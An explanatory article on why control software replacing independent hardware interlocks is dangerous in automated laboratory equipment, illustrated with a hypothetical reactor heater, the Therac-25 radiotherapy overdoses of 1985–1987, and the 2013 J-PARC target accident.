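# Software replacing independent hardware interlocks in automated experimental equipment

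## Interlocks and control software

An interlock is a device, or a piece of logic, that blocks or stops a hazardous action unless a stated physical condition holds. For example, a switch stops a microwave oven when its door opens. Laboratories use interlocks wherever an experiment can hurt somebody. *Interlocks for Personnel and Environmental Protection* (2023), the code for the sites of Britain's Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC), lists ionising radiation, lasers, cryogenic materials, oxygen-depleted rooms and moving machinery among the hazards. Some interlocks contain no electronics, such as trapped-key systems, in which the same key is needed to keep the power on and to open the door to the dangerous area, so nobody can use it for both at once.

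In older machines, the interlock was separate from the controls. It was built from switches and relays, and could stop the machine whatever the controls commanded. Once computers were reading the sensors and driving the motors, they could do the safety checks too, and designers began to leave out the separate hardware. Without it, a single software fault can create a danger and disable the protection against it at once. The best-known case is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that massively overdosed six patients between 1985 and 1987. Builders of automated laboratories, where programs and lately AI systems run the experiments, face the same design choice.

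### A door switch and an X-ray tube

A cabinet X-ray machine is a shielded box with a door, an X-ray tube inside, and a high-voltage generator that feeds the tube. Nobody should be able to reach in while the tube is on. Engineers call the protective action that prevents this, from measurement to result, a safety function. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, divides a safety function into sensor, logic and final element. In the X-ray machine, the sensor is a switch that the closed door holds down. The final element, which physically stops the hazard, is a contactor, a heavy relay in the cable that supplies the generator.

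The logic between the door switch and the contactor can be just a loop of wire. Current from a small supply passes through the switch and then the contactor's coil, and the magnetised coil holds the contacts together against a spring. When the door opens, the switch breaks the loop, the coil loses its magnetism, and the spring pulls the contacts apart, cutting power to the tube.

Somebody opening the door with the tube on is a demand, meaning an event in which harm follows unless the safety function works. The opening of the contactor is the trip. The dead tube is the safe state, which the equipment must reach and then hold. Holding it takes some thought, because a beam that came back as soon as the door swung shut could catch a person still inside a walk-in cabinet. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Cabinet x-ray systems* (2026), the operator must therefore use the start control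 again after any interlock has interrupted the beam. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, likewise wants no trip to reset itself without a good justification. (HSE keeps the word "interlock" for devices that prevent a dangerous command from taking effect, and "trip" for systems that react once a limit has gone. The door switch does both jobs.)

A cut wire, an unplugged supply or a loose terminal in the loop cuts power to the coil, just as opening the door does. Engineers call such a circuit fail-safe because loss of power or signal causes the trip. Some rulebooks define the term more strictly than others. The University of Kansas laser manual defines it by the final element, which must return to its safe position on a trip and whenever its power source fails. The US Department of Energy's student guide, *Radiological Safety Training for Radiation-Producing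 (X-Ray) Devices* (1997), goes further and calls for any reasonably foreseeable failure to leave people safe.

The wire loop easily meets the Kansas definition but only partly meets the DOE one. A contactor's contacts can weld together, and a switch can jam closed. Neither fault shows in daily use, because the machine runs normally until somebody opens the door. The DOE guide therefore advises testing interlocks at least every six months by energising the tube, opening each door in turn, and watching the warning light or the current meter.

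Fail-safe design makes needless trips more frequent, according to Lundteigen, because a loose terminal that would disable an interlock that isn't fail-safe instead stops a healthy machine. Stopping can also be dangerous. A nuclear plant has to keep its cooling water running, and some chemical processes have to continue until the reaction is complete because stopping early could let it run away. HSE distinguishes passive protection, such as removing power, from active protection, such as emergency cooling or injecting an inhibitor. Active protection needs electricity, water or compressed air, and HSE counts those supplies as part of the protective system.

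### Three versions of the same interlock

In the first version, the door switch sits in the loop described above and acts directly on the contactor. When the door is open, the generator has no power, so it cannot produce high voltage even if a bug or typing mistake makes the control computer send the command repeatedly.

The second version keeps the switch and the contactor, but the wires from both run to the control computer. The program reads the switch and, when it finds the door open, turns off the output that energises the coil. The cabinet looks the same from the outside. This version is common. In *The Therac-25* (2017), a retrospective, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson reports that where hardware backups survive in safety-critical systems, software often controls them.

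The third version has no door switch. When the program commands a motor to close the door, it sets a variable in its memory to "shut", and it blocks the "beam on" command unless the variable has that value. A soft limit is a limit that the control software enforces.

The table gives the result of five single faults when somebody opens the door.

| Fault | Wired directly | Wired to the computer | Check in code only |
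|---|---|---|---|
| Contactor welds shut | Beam stays on | Beam stays on | Beam stays on |
| Switch jams closed, or somebody tapes it down | Beam stays on | Beam stays on | No switch to jam |
| Program freezes with its output on | Beam stops | Beam stays on | Beam stays on |
| Program works from an old record of the door | Beam stops | Beam stays on | Beam stays on |
| A second program sends "beam on" and skips the check | Beam stops | Beam stops, if the door routine is still running | Beam stays on |

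A direct wire does not protect against the faults in the first two rows. The US rule addresses them by requiring at least two interlocks on each cabinet door. One of them, but not both, must physically disconnect the generator's supply without relying on any moving part except the door, and the failure of any single component must not disable more than one interlock. The International Labour Organization's ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) says that designers must decide explicitly whether a channel should remain safe after one failure or after two, and that a channel that rarely fails is not necessarily safe when it does.

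The other three rows are program faults, which are more serious than a jammed switch because the program also turns the beam on. A jammed switch is harmless until someone opens the door. If the program's record of the door is wrong, it can start the beam while someone's hand is in the cabinet, and the check that should prevent this reads the same wrong record. The direct wire protects against this because it provides independence, meaning that no single fault can both cause a demand for the safety function and disable that function.

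The computer can safely display the door's state using a spare contact on the switch, as long as opening the door still opens the contactor whatever the program does. Lundteigen describes the same arrangement on offshore platforms, where the control system receives a shutdown valve's position but the safety function does not depend on that signal.

### The example station

An automated laboratory runs several layers of programs, whereas the X-ray cabinet had only one program. Firmware is the program inside an instrument, such as the routine in a heater's control box that holds a temperature by switching the power. A driver translates a general command, such as "heat to 120 °C", into the instructions that a particular instrument accepts. An orchestrator schedules commands and sends them to all the instruments in a workflow. Some laboratories also have an AI planner, an AI system that chooses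 the experiments or writes the command sequences for the orchestrator to run. The firmware, drivers and orchestrator together make up the control software.

The example throughout is a small hypothetical station with illustrative numbers. An 800 W heater warms its one-litre reactor, which has a heat capacity of 2,000 J/K and loses 2 W to the room for each degree above the room temperature of 20 °C. The reactor runs at 120 °C and must not exceed 150 °C. A dosing pump adds reagent, and a robot arm moves samples behind a door. For ordinary contents, the safe state is heater off, pump stopped and arm still. A reaction that generates heat might also need active cooling.

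At 120 °C the reactor is 100 degrees hotter than the room and loses 200 W, so the heater works at a quarter of its power on average. Suppose that it sticks fully on. The temperature climbs until the loss equals the heat going in, which happens at 20 + 800/2 = 420 °C. A real vessel's contents would very likely boil or decompose on the way. The climb is also quick. At 120 °C the surplus is 600 W, or 0.3 degrees per second, and t seconds after the heater sticks the temperature is

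T = 420 − 300·e^(−t/1000) °C

which passes 150 °C after about 105 seconds. Somebody at the next bench might get there in time. Nobody would at three in the morning.

A welded relay could hold the heater on, and a soft limit that rejects requests above 150 °C would not help because the request was for only 120 °C. A frozen temperature reading is worse. If the program keeps using an old value of 118 °C, the control routine calculates that the reactor is two degrees too cold and keeps adding heat, up to full power. The limit check passes because it compares the same 118 °C with 150 °C, and the screen also shows 118 °C.

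LLE, the laser laboratory at the University of Rochester, requires its temperature control systems to have an independent, hardwired over-temperature interlock that interrupts the heater's source power if the controller fails. On the example station, that means a separate temperature sensor and a contactor in the heater's supply cable, with no software between them.

### Why designers move interlocks into software

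When designers leave out such a cut-out, the usual reason is cost. A wired safety function needs its own sensor, cable, relay and final element, and someone has to draw it, install it and keep testing it for as long as the equipment runs. A check in code uses existing sensors, and copying it to another station costs almost nothing. Leveson and Turner, in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, found this reasoning spreading in 1993. AECL, the Canadian manufacturer, had decided not to duplicate all the interlocks of its earlier machines because the computer could monitor the hardware. Other companies were deciding that hardware interlocks were not worth the expense, or trusted software more than hardware. Leveson found the practice still widespread in 2017.

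Limited space also encourages sharing hardware between systems. Even on oil platforms, Lundteigen describes operators who let two shutdown systems share one large valve because of the room and the number of valves involved, though each system keeps its own small solenoid valve to close it. A fume cupboard has far less room, and every extra probe needs a port in the lid of a one-litre vessel.

Flexibility probably matters more in research than in industry, because a research rig may change every week. A limit of 150 °C suits one solvent, but the next may need 90 °C. Software can read the limit from the recipe file and apply it automatically. A wired limit has to be adjusted by hand, and someone may forget to do it. If it stays at 90 °C, it will stop the following week's safe run at 120 °C.

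A simple switch trips whenever a loose connector briefly interrupts its signal, and a needless stop overnight can ruin a twelve-hour synthesis. Software can avoid such stops by averaging its readings or by waiting for ten seconds of high temperature before it acts. If the heater is stuck on, the reactor's temperature is still rising by 0.27 °C per second as it passes 150 °C, so a ten-second wait adds nearly 3 °C. A designer can allow for this by setting the limit lower.

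Software can also make checks that no switch can. If the heater has drawn full power for a minute from 120 °C, the reactor should be about 17 degrees hotter. If the temperature reading has not changed, the probe has slipped out of the liquid or the value has frozen. A program that compares power with temperature can detect either fault, provided that the comparison itself is still running. A program can also add up everything the dosing pump has delivered and stop the pump before the vessel overflows, or check the robot arm's path before the arm moves. These checks are the best argument for safety logic in software, but unlike the other motives discussed here, they give no reason to remove the hardwired interlock, because a program can compare power with temperature equally well with a thermal cut-out in the heater's supply.

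## The Therac-25 accidents

AECL sold two similar radiotherapy machines, the Therac-20, which had hardware interlocks, and its successor, the Therac-25, which relied largely on software. Both are linear accelerators, which treat tumours with fast electrons. Electrons reach only shallow tissue, so for deeper tumours the machine first converts them into X-rays. Most of what is known about the accidents comes from Leveson and Turner, who worked from lawsuits, letters and government records. According to *Medical Devices*, a later book appendix based on their report, nobody officially investigated the accidents, so information about how AECL developed and checked the software is incomplete.

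### How the machine could overdose a patient

An accelerator produces a narrow, concentrated beam that is dangerous to living tissue until it is spread out. In electron mode, the Therac-25's computer sets the beam's energy between 5 and 25 million electron volts (MeV), and magnets scan the beam across the treatment area. In X-ray mode, the energy is always 25 MeV. The electrons hit a target, which gives off X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter called a flattener evens out the dose across the field. The flattener absorbs so much radiation that X-ray mode needs about 100 times the electron current of electron mode.

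A turntable moves the equipment for each mode into the beam. One position holds the scanning magnets, and another holds the target and flattener. Both include an ion chamber, the instrument that measures the dose. The third, the field-light position, has a mirror and a lamp that show the operator where the beam will fall on the patient. It has no ion chamber because the beam should never be on when the turntable is in that position.

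Two combinations of beam and turntable position are therefore dangerous. If the beam runs at X-ray current while the turntable is in the electron position, neither the target nor the flattener is between the beam and the patient. If the turntable is in the field-light position, the beam meets only a steel mirror, and no ion chamber is in place to measure the patient's dose.

Manufacturers traditionally used electromechanical interlocks to keep the beam off unless the turntable was in the right place. AECL and a French company, CGR, made the Therac-20 by adding a minicomputer to an older CGR accelerator that could run without one. The Therac-20 still had mechanical interlocks, and independent circuits monitored the scanning of the electron beam.

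AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer from the start and had the commercial version ready in late 1982. It still had some protective hardware, including a system that cut power after a hardware malfunction. But the same program moved the turntable, checked its position and turned on the beam. Three microswitches sent the turntable's position to the computer as three bits, much as the door switch does in the second version of the X-ray cabinet.

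### The six overdoses

AECL installed eleven Therac-25s, five in the United States and six in Canada. The table lists the six known overdoses. The rad is an older unit of absorbed radiation, equal to a hundredth of a gray. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads. A dose of 500 rads to the whole body kills about half of people exposed to it, but these overdoses were to small areas of the body.

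| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Kennestone, Marietta, Georgia | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 rads | Lost a breast and the use of her shoulder and arm |
| 26 July 1985 | Ontario Cancer Foundation, Hamilton | 13,000–17,000 rads | Died of her cancer in November; would have needed a hip replacement |
| December 1985 | Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital, Washington | No figure; much less than in 1987 | Skin ulcer and dead tissue, which needed surgery |
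| 21 March 1986 | East Texas Cancer Center, Tyler | 16,500–25,000 rads | Died of complications five months later |
| 11 April 1986 | East Texas Cancer Center, Tyler | About 25,000 rads | Died three weeks later |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital, Washington | 8,000–10,000 rads | Died of complications in April; already had terminal cancer |

These figures are rough because nobody has a reliable measurement from the accidents themselves. Physicists and AECL staff estimated the doses afterwards, in some cases by repeating the fault. After the second Tyler accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, measured 804 rads, then realised that the radiation had exceeded what his ion chamber could register. He adjusted his method and got a figure above 4,000. AECL's own test gave 25,000 rads at the centre of the field. Clinics that simulated the faults got widely varying doses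 because an accelerator fires its beam in pulses, and the software chose very different starting pulse rates on different machines.

### The editing fault at Tyler

In March 1986 a man came to the Tyler clinic for 180 rads of electrons to his upper back. The operator typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed the letter to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen. The screen now showed electron mode, but the beam was still set for X-rays.

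The software ran several tasks at once, and the tasks exchanged information through shared variables. A keyboard task stored the chosen mode and energy in a variable two bytes long. A task called Hand used one byte to position the turntable. Datent, the data-entry routine, used the other byte to look up the beam settings. From AECL's description of the code, Leveson and Turner reconstructed the sequence:

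1. The operator types "x" and moves through the rest of the form to the command line at the bottom. The keyboard task sets a flag to show that data entry is complete.
2. Datent looks up the settings for X-ray mode, sends them to the hardware and starts setting the bending magnets. This takes about 8 seconds.
3. There are several magnets, and a delay routine runs for each one. The routine is supposed to look for edits while it waits, but it does so only when a second flag is on. By mistake, it switches that flag off at the end of its first run.
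4. During the later delays, the operator changes "x" to "e" and returns to the command line. The keyboard task updates the shared variable, and Hand moves the turntable to the electron position.
5. The magnets are ready. Datent has not detected the edit, and the completion flag is still on because it records only that the cursor has been to the command line. The program moves on to the next phase and does not run Datent again.
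6. The operator turns on the beam with X-ray settings and the turntable in the electron position.

Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on the timing of activities that run at the same time. The overdose occurred only when somebody edited the prescription quickly, as an experienced operator would. Two AECL engineers spent a day testing the machine after the first Tyler accident and could not reproduce the fault. The clinic resumed treating patients on 7 April, and the second overdose followed four days later. *Fatal Dose* (Rose, 1994), a magazine account of the accidents, describes how Hager and the operator stayed that Friday evening and retyped the prescription for hours until the error message came back. AECL reproduced the fault only after Hager had explained how fast to type.

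The software apparently had no check to detect the mismatch between the turntable and the beam settings. Its shutdown for excessive radiation was too slow. The program read the size of each pulse from the ion chambers and cut off the high voltage only after three consecutive high readings, which took 300 milliseconds. If 25,000 rads arrived at an even rate in that time, the patient had received his prescribed 180 rads after about 2 milliseconds.

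A ten-second wait is acceptable for the example station's heater, but the Therac-25's beam could deliver a fatal dose before the third reading. Its ion chambers saturated, as Hager's had, so the console showed an underdose. In March the operator pressed the key to proceed and gave the patient a second burst.

### The counter fault at Yakima

The patient at Yakima in January 1987 was due to receive 86 rads from two small film exposures to check position and a 79-rad X-ray treatment. After the film exposures, the operator went into the room and turned the turntable to the field-light position to check the beam's aim. He then gave the "set" command, either with a button on the hand control or at the console, which should have returned the turntable to its treatment position. The console showed that the beam was ready, and he turned it on with the turntable still in the field-light position.

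This time the program did have a relevant check. While the machine waited for everything to be ready, a routine called Set-Up Test ran several hundred times, adding one to a variable called Class3 on each pass. Another task, the housekeeper, read Class3 and checked the turntable's position unless the value was zero. If the position was wrong, the housekeeper set a fault flag, and Set-Up Test would not allow treatment to start.

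The Class3 variable was one byte long, so adding one to its maximum value of 255 returned it to zero. As a result, the housekeeper task did not check the turntable on every 256th pass. The operator gave the "set" command during one of these passes, so the program set no fault flag and turned on the full 25 MeV beam without the target in place and without scanning.

A command given at a random moment had about one chance in 256 of arriving while Class3 was zero. The software started its tasks every 0.1 seconds, so if Set-Up Test ran once per cycle, Class3 returned to zero about every 26 seconds. The investigators could not reproduce the overdose. AECL spent a week checking the hardware before it examined the software and found the flaw. The repaired Set-Up Test sets Class3 to a fixed nonzero value instead of adding to it.

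This accident could happen even when the turntable's switches worked. A circuit running directly from those switches to the beam's power supply would have kept the beam off regardless of the value of the software variable Class3.

The misplaced turntable also kept the machine from measuring the dose. The ion chambers are on the turntable, and neither is in the beam when the turntable is in the field-light position. The console showed no dose, and the beam stayed on for 5 or 6 seconds, probably because the radiation shutdown had little or no signal to act on. The same fault exposed the patient and disabled the sensor that should have detected the exposure, which independent safeguards are meant to prevent.

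### What is unknown about the first three accidents

Leveson and Turner conclude that there is no way to determine which software errors were involved in the three accidents of 1985. The Kennestone accident has the least evidence; the machine's printout of treatment data was switched off there. The patient was having electron treatment near her collarbone, and about two weeks later she had a matching burn on her back, as though the beam had gone through her. Tim Still, the clinic's physicist, asked AECL whether the machine could produce electrons without scanning them. Three days later, AECL's engineers told him that it could not.

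Still also tried to reproduce the fault. According to Rose, he stayed late and fired beams into water and air, but whenever he changed any part of the prescription at the console, the safety system shut off the beam. That result does not rule out the editing fault, since nobody yet knew that typing speed mattered. AECL's quality control manager later testified that the company had found a "cursor up" problem at Kennestone and another clinic in early 1985, and again that summer, and each time had thought it was fixed. It is unknown whether that problem was related to the overdose.

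AECL blamed the Hamilton accident on a faulty microswitch, but its engineers could not reproduce the failure, and the company told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could only suspect the cause. The engineers also found weaknesses in the turntable design. One wrong bit from the three switches could make the turntable's position ambiguous, and the plunger that was supposed to lock the turntable in place could extend when the turntable was far out of position.

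The counter fault seems a better explanation for Hamilton. The console there showed no dose through five attempts, much as the one at Yakima did in 1987. If the patient's 13,000–17,000 rads came from five equal bursts, each burst was about 3,000 rads, compared with 4,000–5,000 at Yakima. Those figures are fairly close given how much the pulse rate varied between machines. After a conference call with AECL in January 1987, Ed Miller of the FDA also thought that the two accidents probably had the same cause.

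The first Yakima burn had the same striped pattern as the 1987 burn, but this is weaker evidence. The 1987 stripes matched the slots in a blocking tray in the path of the radiation, and any overdose through such a tray could leave similar stripes. Rose states as fact that the counter fault caused the Hamilton accident and both Yakima accidents. The evidence makes this plausible, at least for Hamilton, but doesn't prove it.

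Uncertainty about the fault behind the Hamilton accident matters less for choosing an interlock than for fixing the code, because AECL had to find a software fault before it could repair it. If the turntable was in the field-light position, an independent position interlock would have kept the beam off whether the fault was in a switch or in the counter.

### The same editing fault on the Therac-20

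AECL based the Therac-25's software on that of the earlier Therac-6 and borrowed routines from the Therac-20 to handle electron mode. After the Tyler accidents, physicists with Therac-20s wondered whether their machines had the same fault. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago's Joint Center for Radiation Therapy, could not reproduce it at first but found it two months later while investigating a different problem.

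Borger's centre used its Therac-20 to teach students. Whenever a new class began, fuses blew and circuit breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, then the trouble disappeared for months. Borger realised that new students made many kinds of mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. He experimented with their editing sequences, found that certain sequences coincided with the blown fuses, and traced the problem to the bug that Leveson and Turner describe in the Therac-25. On the Therac-20 the bug was only a nuisance, because independent circuits that monitored the electron beam's scanning kept the beam from turning on.

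The Therac-20 and Therac-25 come close to a natural experiment, since they had the same software fault but different protection. The Therac-20 avoided accidents even though students repeatedly typed the dangerous sequence, because the hardware tripped and kept the beam off each time. These trips show how the protection worked, which a comparison of accident rates alone could not do.

The comparison has limits. The Therac-20 was an older design with a maximum energy of 20 MeV, and much of its software was different, so the same editing mistake may have produced a different, perhaps less dangerous, combination of beam and turntable settings. Leveson and Turner do not say whether a patient was ever on the table when a breaker tripped, and students may well have been practising on an empty machine. They also do not report how many treatments the Therac-20s gave, so nobody can calculate from their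 account how much the interlocks reduced the accident rate. Borger's finding concerns only the editing fault, and it is unknown whether the Therac-20 had anything like the counter fault.

The finding is strong evidence that independent hardware can make this particular software fault harmless, but weaker evidence about how many accidents such hardware prevents overall. The later history of the Therac-25 does not isolate the effect of hardware interlocks, because AECL added them in the same programme that repaired the known software faults.

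The Therac-20's protective circuits also hid a fault in its software. The breakers had been tripping ever since the centre acquired the machine, but nobody traced the cause to the software because the breakers prevented any injury. The Therac-25's code had the same fault, and the machine lacked those circuits.

### How the hardware interlocks came back

Several people asked for independent protection before the Tyler accidents. In September 1985 a consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic recommended a system separate from the computer to verify the turntable's position, and suggested using a potentiometer, a variable resistor whose output changes as the turntable rotates. Canada's Radiation Protection Bureau asked AECL for an independent position interlock that November. The clinic's lawyer repeated the request in January 1986 and reported continuing trouble with the turntable, including four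 incidents at Hamilton.

AECL did not install one. It had already changed how the computer interpreted the three switches, so that a single switch failure would no longer make the turntable's position ambiguous, and had added a software check that the turntable was moving. The company told hospitals that these changes had made the machine safer by at least five orders of magnitude. The Canadian bureau also wanted any dose-rate malfunction to end the treatment, so that the operator could not continue it. AECL instead reduced the number of permitted retries from five to three.

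An independent interlock that blocked the beam in the field-light position would have prevented the 1987 Yakima overdose. It might also have prevented the December 1985 overdose, although AECL would hardly have had time to install it in the month after the bureau's letter. It would not by itself have prevented the Tyler overdoses, because the turntable was in a permitted position, but the wrong one for the beam. Preventing those would have required a device that checked the turntable position against the beam, or one that reacted to the first excessive pulse.

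AECL first responded to the Tyler accidents with a letter telling users to remove the cap from the "cursor up" key and fix its contacts open with electrical tape. The FDA objected that the letter neither described the defect nor explained the danger. The agency declared the machine defective in May 1986 and demanded a corrective action plan. AECL's plan, submitted in June, included a software change that would shut off the beam after one high pulse instead of three, and a separate circuit board that would do the same thing independently of the software and that only administrative staff could reset.

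An independent hardware shutdown had been proposed seven months before the last overdose. AECL and the FDA spent the rest of 1986 exchanging revisions, partly because AECL had little documentation of the software and no single test plan for it. Clinics kept using the machines in the meantime, and Yakima's had not received the changes when the accident happened in January 1987. AECL's quality assurance manager told the FDA that the changes would have prevented the accident. It is not obvious that the single-pulse circuit would have done so, because it took its signal from the ion chambers.

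Some hospitals added their own safeguards. The Vancouver clinic had installed an interlock, which AECL called redundant, to check the current from the electron gun. Rose reports that before Princess Margaret Hospital in Toronto treated any patients with its Therac-25, it fitted a monitor that measured the dose in each pulse and stopped excessive ones.

The second Yakima accident changed the FDA's position. Until then, the agency had mostly pressed AECL to document, test and correct the software. A senior FDA official now wrote that even if the latest fix worked, he was not convinced that the software had no other dangerous faults. According to Leveson and Turner, the agency concluded that software alone could not assure safe operation. On 10 February 1987, the FDA told AECL that a hardware interlock on the turntable appeared necessary, and that hospitals should stop using the machine for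 routine treatment until AECL had completed an approved plan. Canada's health department gave similar instructions, and the recommendation against routine use lasted until August.

AECL had announced a week earlier that it would add a potentiometer, a hardware turntable interlock and the hardware single-pulse shutdown. These additions also needed checking. In April, FDA reviewers found that AECL's description of the interlock circuit had confused high signals with low ones, and they questioned the reliability of the potentiometer design. Software test results meant to show that AECL had fixed the editing fault appeared to show the opposite. AECL said a technician had filled in the form incorrectly.

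AECL issued its final plan in July 1987. Judging by Leveson and Turner's descriptions, the plan's main measures would have affected the two known faults as follows.

| Measure | Editing fault at Tyler | Counter fault at Yakima |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the editing code | Prevents the mismatch | No effect |
| Correct the Class3 code | No effect | Restores the turntable check |
| Hardware shutdown after one high pulse | Stops the beam after the first pulse | Uncertain, because no ion chamber is in the beam |
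| Block the beam in the field-light position and between positions | No effect, because the turntable is in the electron position | Keeps the beam off |
| Require the target and flattener whenever the bending magnet is set for X-rays | Keeps the beam off, if the interlock reads the magnet and not the program's record | Keeps the beam off |

Each software correction removes one known fault, while the hardware measures also protect against undiscovered faults that lead to the same dangerous condition. No single hardware measure clearly covers everything, so the final plan needed several. The potentiometer also showed operators the turntable's exact position. Users had asked for a fixed ion chamber that would not move out of the beam with the turntable. AECL left this out of the plan, but Halifax had already installed one and Yakima was doing so.

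The FDA had made its approval depend on an independent safety analysis. A draft of that analysis listed four more functions that could be hazardous and that the plan did not yet cover: electron scanning, energy selection, beam shutoff, and calibration or steering. An outside consultant then inspected the code and found no sequence that would cause the software to malfunction in scanning or energy selection. But the code was so complex, and the time so short, that the inspection could not provide high confidence in the software's reliability. AECL therefore decided to add interlocks independent of the computer for both functions, and expected to finish the hardware changes by mid-1989. The Therac-20 had included independent protection for electron scanning from the beginning.

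## How control software hides faults from operators

A Therac-25 operator sat outside a shielded room and followed the treatment on a screen. At Hamilton and at Tyler, the screen showed too little radiation when the patient had received far too much, so each operator turned the beam on again. A hardware interlock works regardless of what the operator believes. Once software has replaced it, the operator has to notice the danger, often relying only on information from the software that has failed. Leveson and Turner write that the patients' reactions were the only real sign of how serious the machine's problems were.

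### Readings that fail low

An ion chamber holds gas between two charged plates. Radiation knocks electrons off the gas atoms, the plates collect the charge, and the resulting current indicates the dose rate. If the radiation is too intense, many of the charges recombine before they reach a plate, and the reading falls far below the true value. The Therac-25's unscanned beam saturated its chambers this way.

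In the first Tyler accident the console showed that the patient had received 6 monitor units, the units in which the machine counted dose, out of 202. As 202 units corresponded to 180 rads, the displayed dose was about 5 rads, too low by a factor of at least 3,000. (The comparison is rough, because the overdose fell on a spot about a centimetre across.)

A falsely high reading would have been much safer, because the operator would have stopped the treatment. A reading of 6 units out of 202 instead gave the operator a reason to deliver the other 196. A low reading with the beam on can mean either a weak beam or a sensor that can no longer measure it, and the program did nothing to distinguish the two. According to an FDA memorandum that Leveson and Turner quote, it did not warn the operator when the chambers were saturated.

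Temperature sensors can also fail by reading too low. The example station's reactor might use a thermocouple, two wires of different metals whose voltage depends on the temperature where they join. If the insulation wears through and the wires touch outside the vessel, the thermocouple measures the temperature at that point, which may be close to room temperature. The control routine then adds heat in response to the low reading.

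A designer can sometimes choose how a controller responds to a failed sensor. Many temperature controllers can be set to treat a broken thermocouple wire as a very high temperature and turn the heater off. This setting does not help when the thermocouple wires touch each other, because they still produce a believable voltage. The station needs a second sensor to detect that fault.

### "Malfunction 54" and the proceed key

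The Therac-25 reported a fault in both accidents. Many of its messages were the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64 identifying a signal channel in the computer. The operator's manual did not mention the codes, and the maintenance manual listed them without explaining them. At Tyler, a sheet on the side of the machine described Malfunction 54 as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant a dose either too high or too low, so the same message could indicate a harmless fault or a lethal one.

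The machine could stop in two ways. A "treatment suspend" required a complete reset. After a "treatment pause", the operator could resume with the same settings by pressing "P" for "proceed", and the software allowed this up to five times before it forced a suspend. The type of stop therefore signaled to the operator how seriously to take a fault, and Malfunction 54 caused only a pause.

On 26 July 1985, a 40-year-old woman came to the Hamilton clinic for her 24th treatment on the Therac-25. Five seconds after the operator turned on the beam, the machine shut down and the console showed "H-tilt", "no dose" and "treatment pause". The operator pressed "P", which was standard practice, and expected the machine to deliver the dose this time. It shut down again, still showing no dose. The operator pressed "P" three more times, with the same result.

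After the fifth pause, the machine went into suspend and the operator called a hospital technician, who found nothing wrong. The patient described a burning sensation in her hip, like an electric tingling shock. The clinic treated six more patients on the machine that day and took it out of service only after the patient returned on 29 July with pain and swelling.

If each burst was about 3,000 rads, the first press of "P" brought the total to about 6,000 and the fourth to about 15,000. An immediate suspend could have prevented four-fifths of the dose, though it would not have prevented an injury. AECL's later limit of three retries would still have allowed roughly 9,000 rads, if the software counted them the same way.

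Blaming the operators for pressing "P" would be unfair. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, all apparently underdoses. Investigating each one for ten minutes would have taken six hours and forty minutes. The Tyler operator testified that the machine stopped for many reasons, most of which did not affect patient safety, and that her instructors had described so many safety mechanisms that an overdose seemed virtually impossible. In her experience, pressing "P" had always been the right response until March 1986.

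The operator also had no other way to find out what was happening, because on the day of the first Tyler accident the video display was unplugged and the intercom was broken. The patient was already getting up from the table to look for help when she pressed "P", and she learned that something was wrong when he pounded on the door. At the second accident, three weeks later, the intercom was working, so she heard a loud noise from the machine and her patient moaning, and ran into the room instead of pressing the key.

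### Clearing the alarms at J-PARC

Better messages might not have been enough. After an accident on 23 May 2013 at the Japan Proton Accelerator Research Complex (J-PARC) in Tokai, specialists who understood their alarms reset them one by one. J-PARC's Hadron Experimental Facility makes particles for physics experiments by directing protons at a small gold target. The accelerator normally releases about 30 trillion protons over two seconds. That morning, the power supply of a magnet that regulates the release did not respond to its control signal for 0.3 seconds, and then its current jumped to 159 amperes. About 20 trillion protons hit the target in 5 milliseconds, and the heat damaged it.

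The Japan Times' *J-PARC leak signals poor sense of crisis* (2013) says that a researcher in charge decided there was no danger and restarted the equipment 13 minutes later. The timing matches the official record, but several people took part in the decision. JAEA and KEK, the two bodies that run J-PARC, list who knew and decided what in a table in their second report to Japan's nuclear regulator, *大強度陽子加速器施設Ｊ-ＰＡＲＣハドロン実験施設における放射性物質の漏えいについて* (2013). At about 11:55 the machine protection system stopped the beam. By about 12:06 the staff had dealt with its signals as follows.

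| Signal | How staff explained it | Why they reset it |
|---|---|---|
| "Tracking error" in the magnet's power supply | They could not; it had never appeared before | The normal reset procedure worked |
| Overvoltage in the same supply | A fairly frequent signal | It usually caused no trouble after a restart |
| Overcurrent in the supply of a related magnet | A fairly frequent signal | It usually caused no trouble after a restart |
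| Beam loss in the accelerator ring | A misfire of a different magnet, which happened every few months | Restarting after such misfires was routine |
| Beam loss in the hadron facility | A problem upstream, in the accelerator | Magnet currents and vacuum looked normal |

Each explanation was reasonable by itself, but together the signals fitted another one: the supply had malfunctioned and thrown the beam at the target. A specialist in the extraction system, working in Tsukuba, noticed the log entries at about 15:00 and began to analyse the stored data. By 17:18 he had warned the person responsible for the facility's beam equipment that the target might be damaged.

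The power-supply specialist took the successful reset as a sign that the supply had recovered. But a successful reset shows only that the fault is absent at that moment, and an intermittent fault is absent most of the time. Koseki and Hasegawa, in *Present Status of J-PARC*, trace this fault to a circuit board that had aged through overheating. The board's voltage dropped, and the supply stopped receiving the correct settings. Evidently the board could still work well enough for a reset to succeed.

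Before restarting fully, the operators fired a single pulse, the usual test after a trip, and confirmed that it reached the target normally. Continuous beam resumed at about 12:08. The test had checked the beam's path but not the condition of the target.

More evidence appeared over the next two hours. By about 12:15 the yield of particles from the target had fallen to 40% of its usual value. The shift leader thought the beam had drifted, adjusted its position, and took the yield's recovery as confirmation. The target's temperature reading looked normal. By 13:30 radiation in the hall was about ten times the usual operating level, and staff considered a misdirected beam, leaking activated air or a faulty monitor as possible causes. They stopped the beam at 14:26.

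At 15:15 staff turned on the ventilation fans to check whether the monitors were working properly. The readings fell, which showed that the radioactivity was in the air, and the fans had blown some of it outdoors. They restarted the beam at about 15:32 for another adjustment and stopped it for good at 16:15. People began to leave the hall at about 17:30. According to Koseki and Hasegawa, 34 workers received between 0.1 and 1.7 millisieverts, all below the legal limit.

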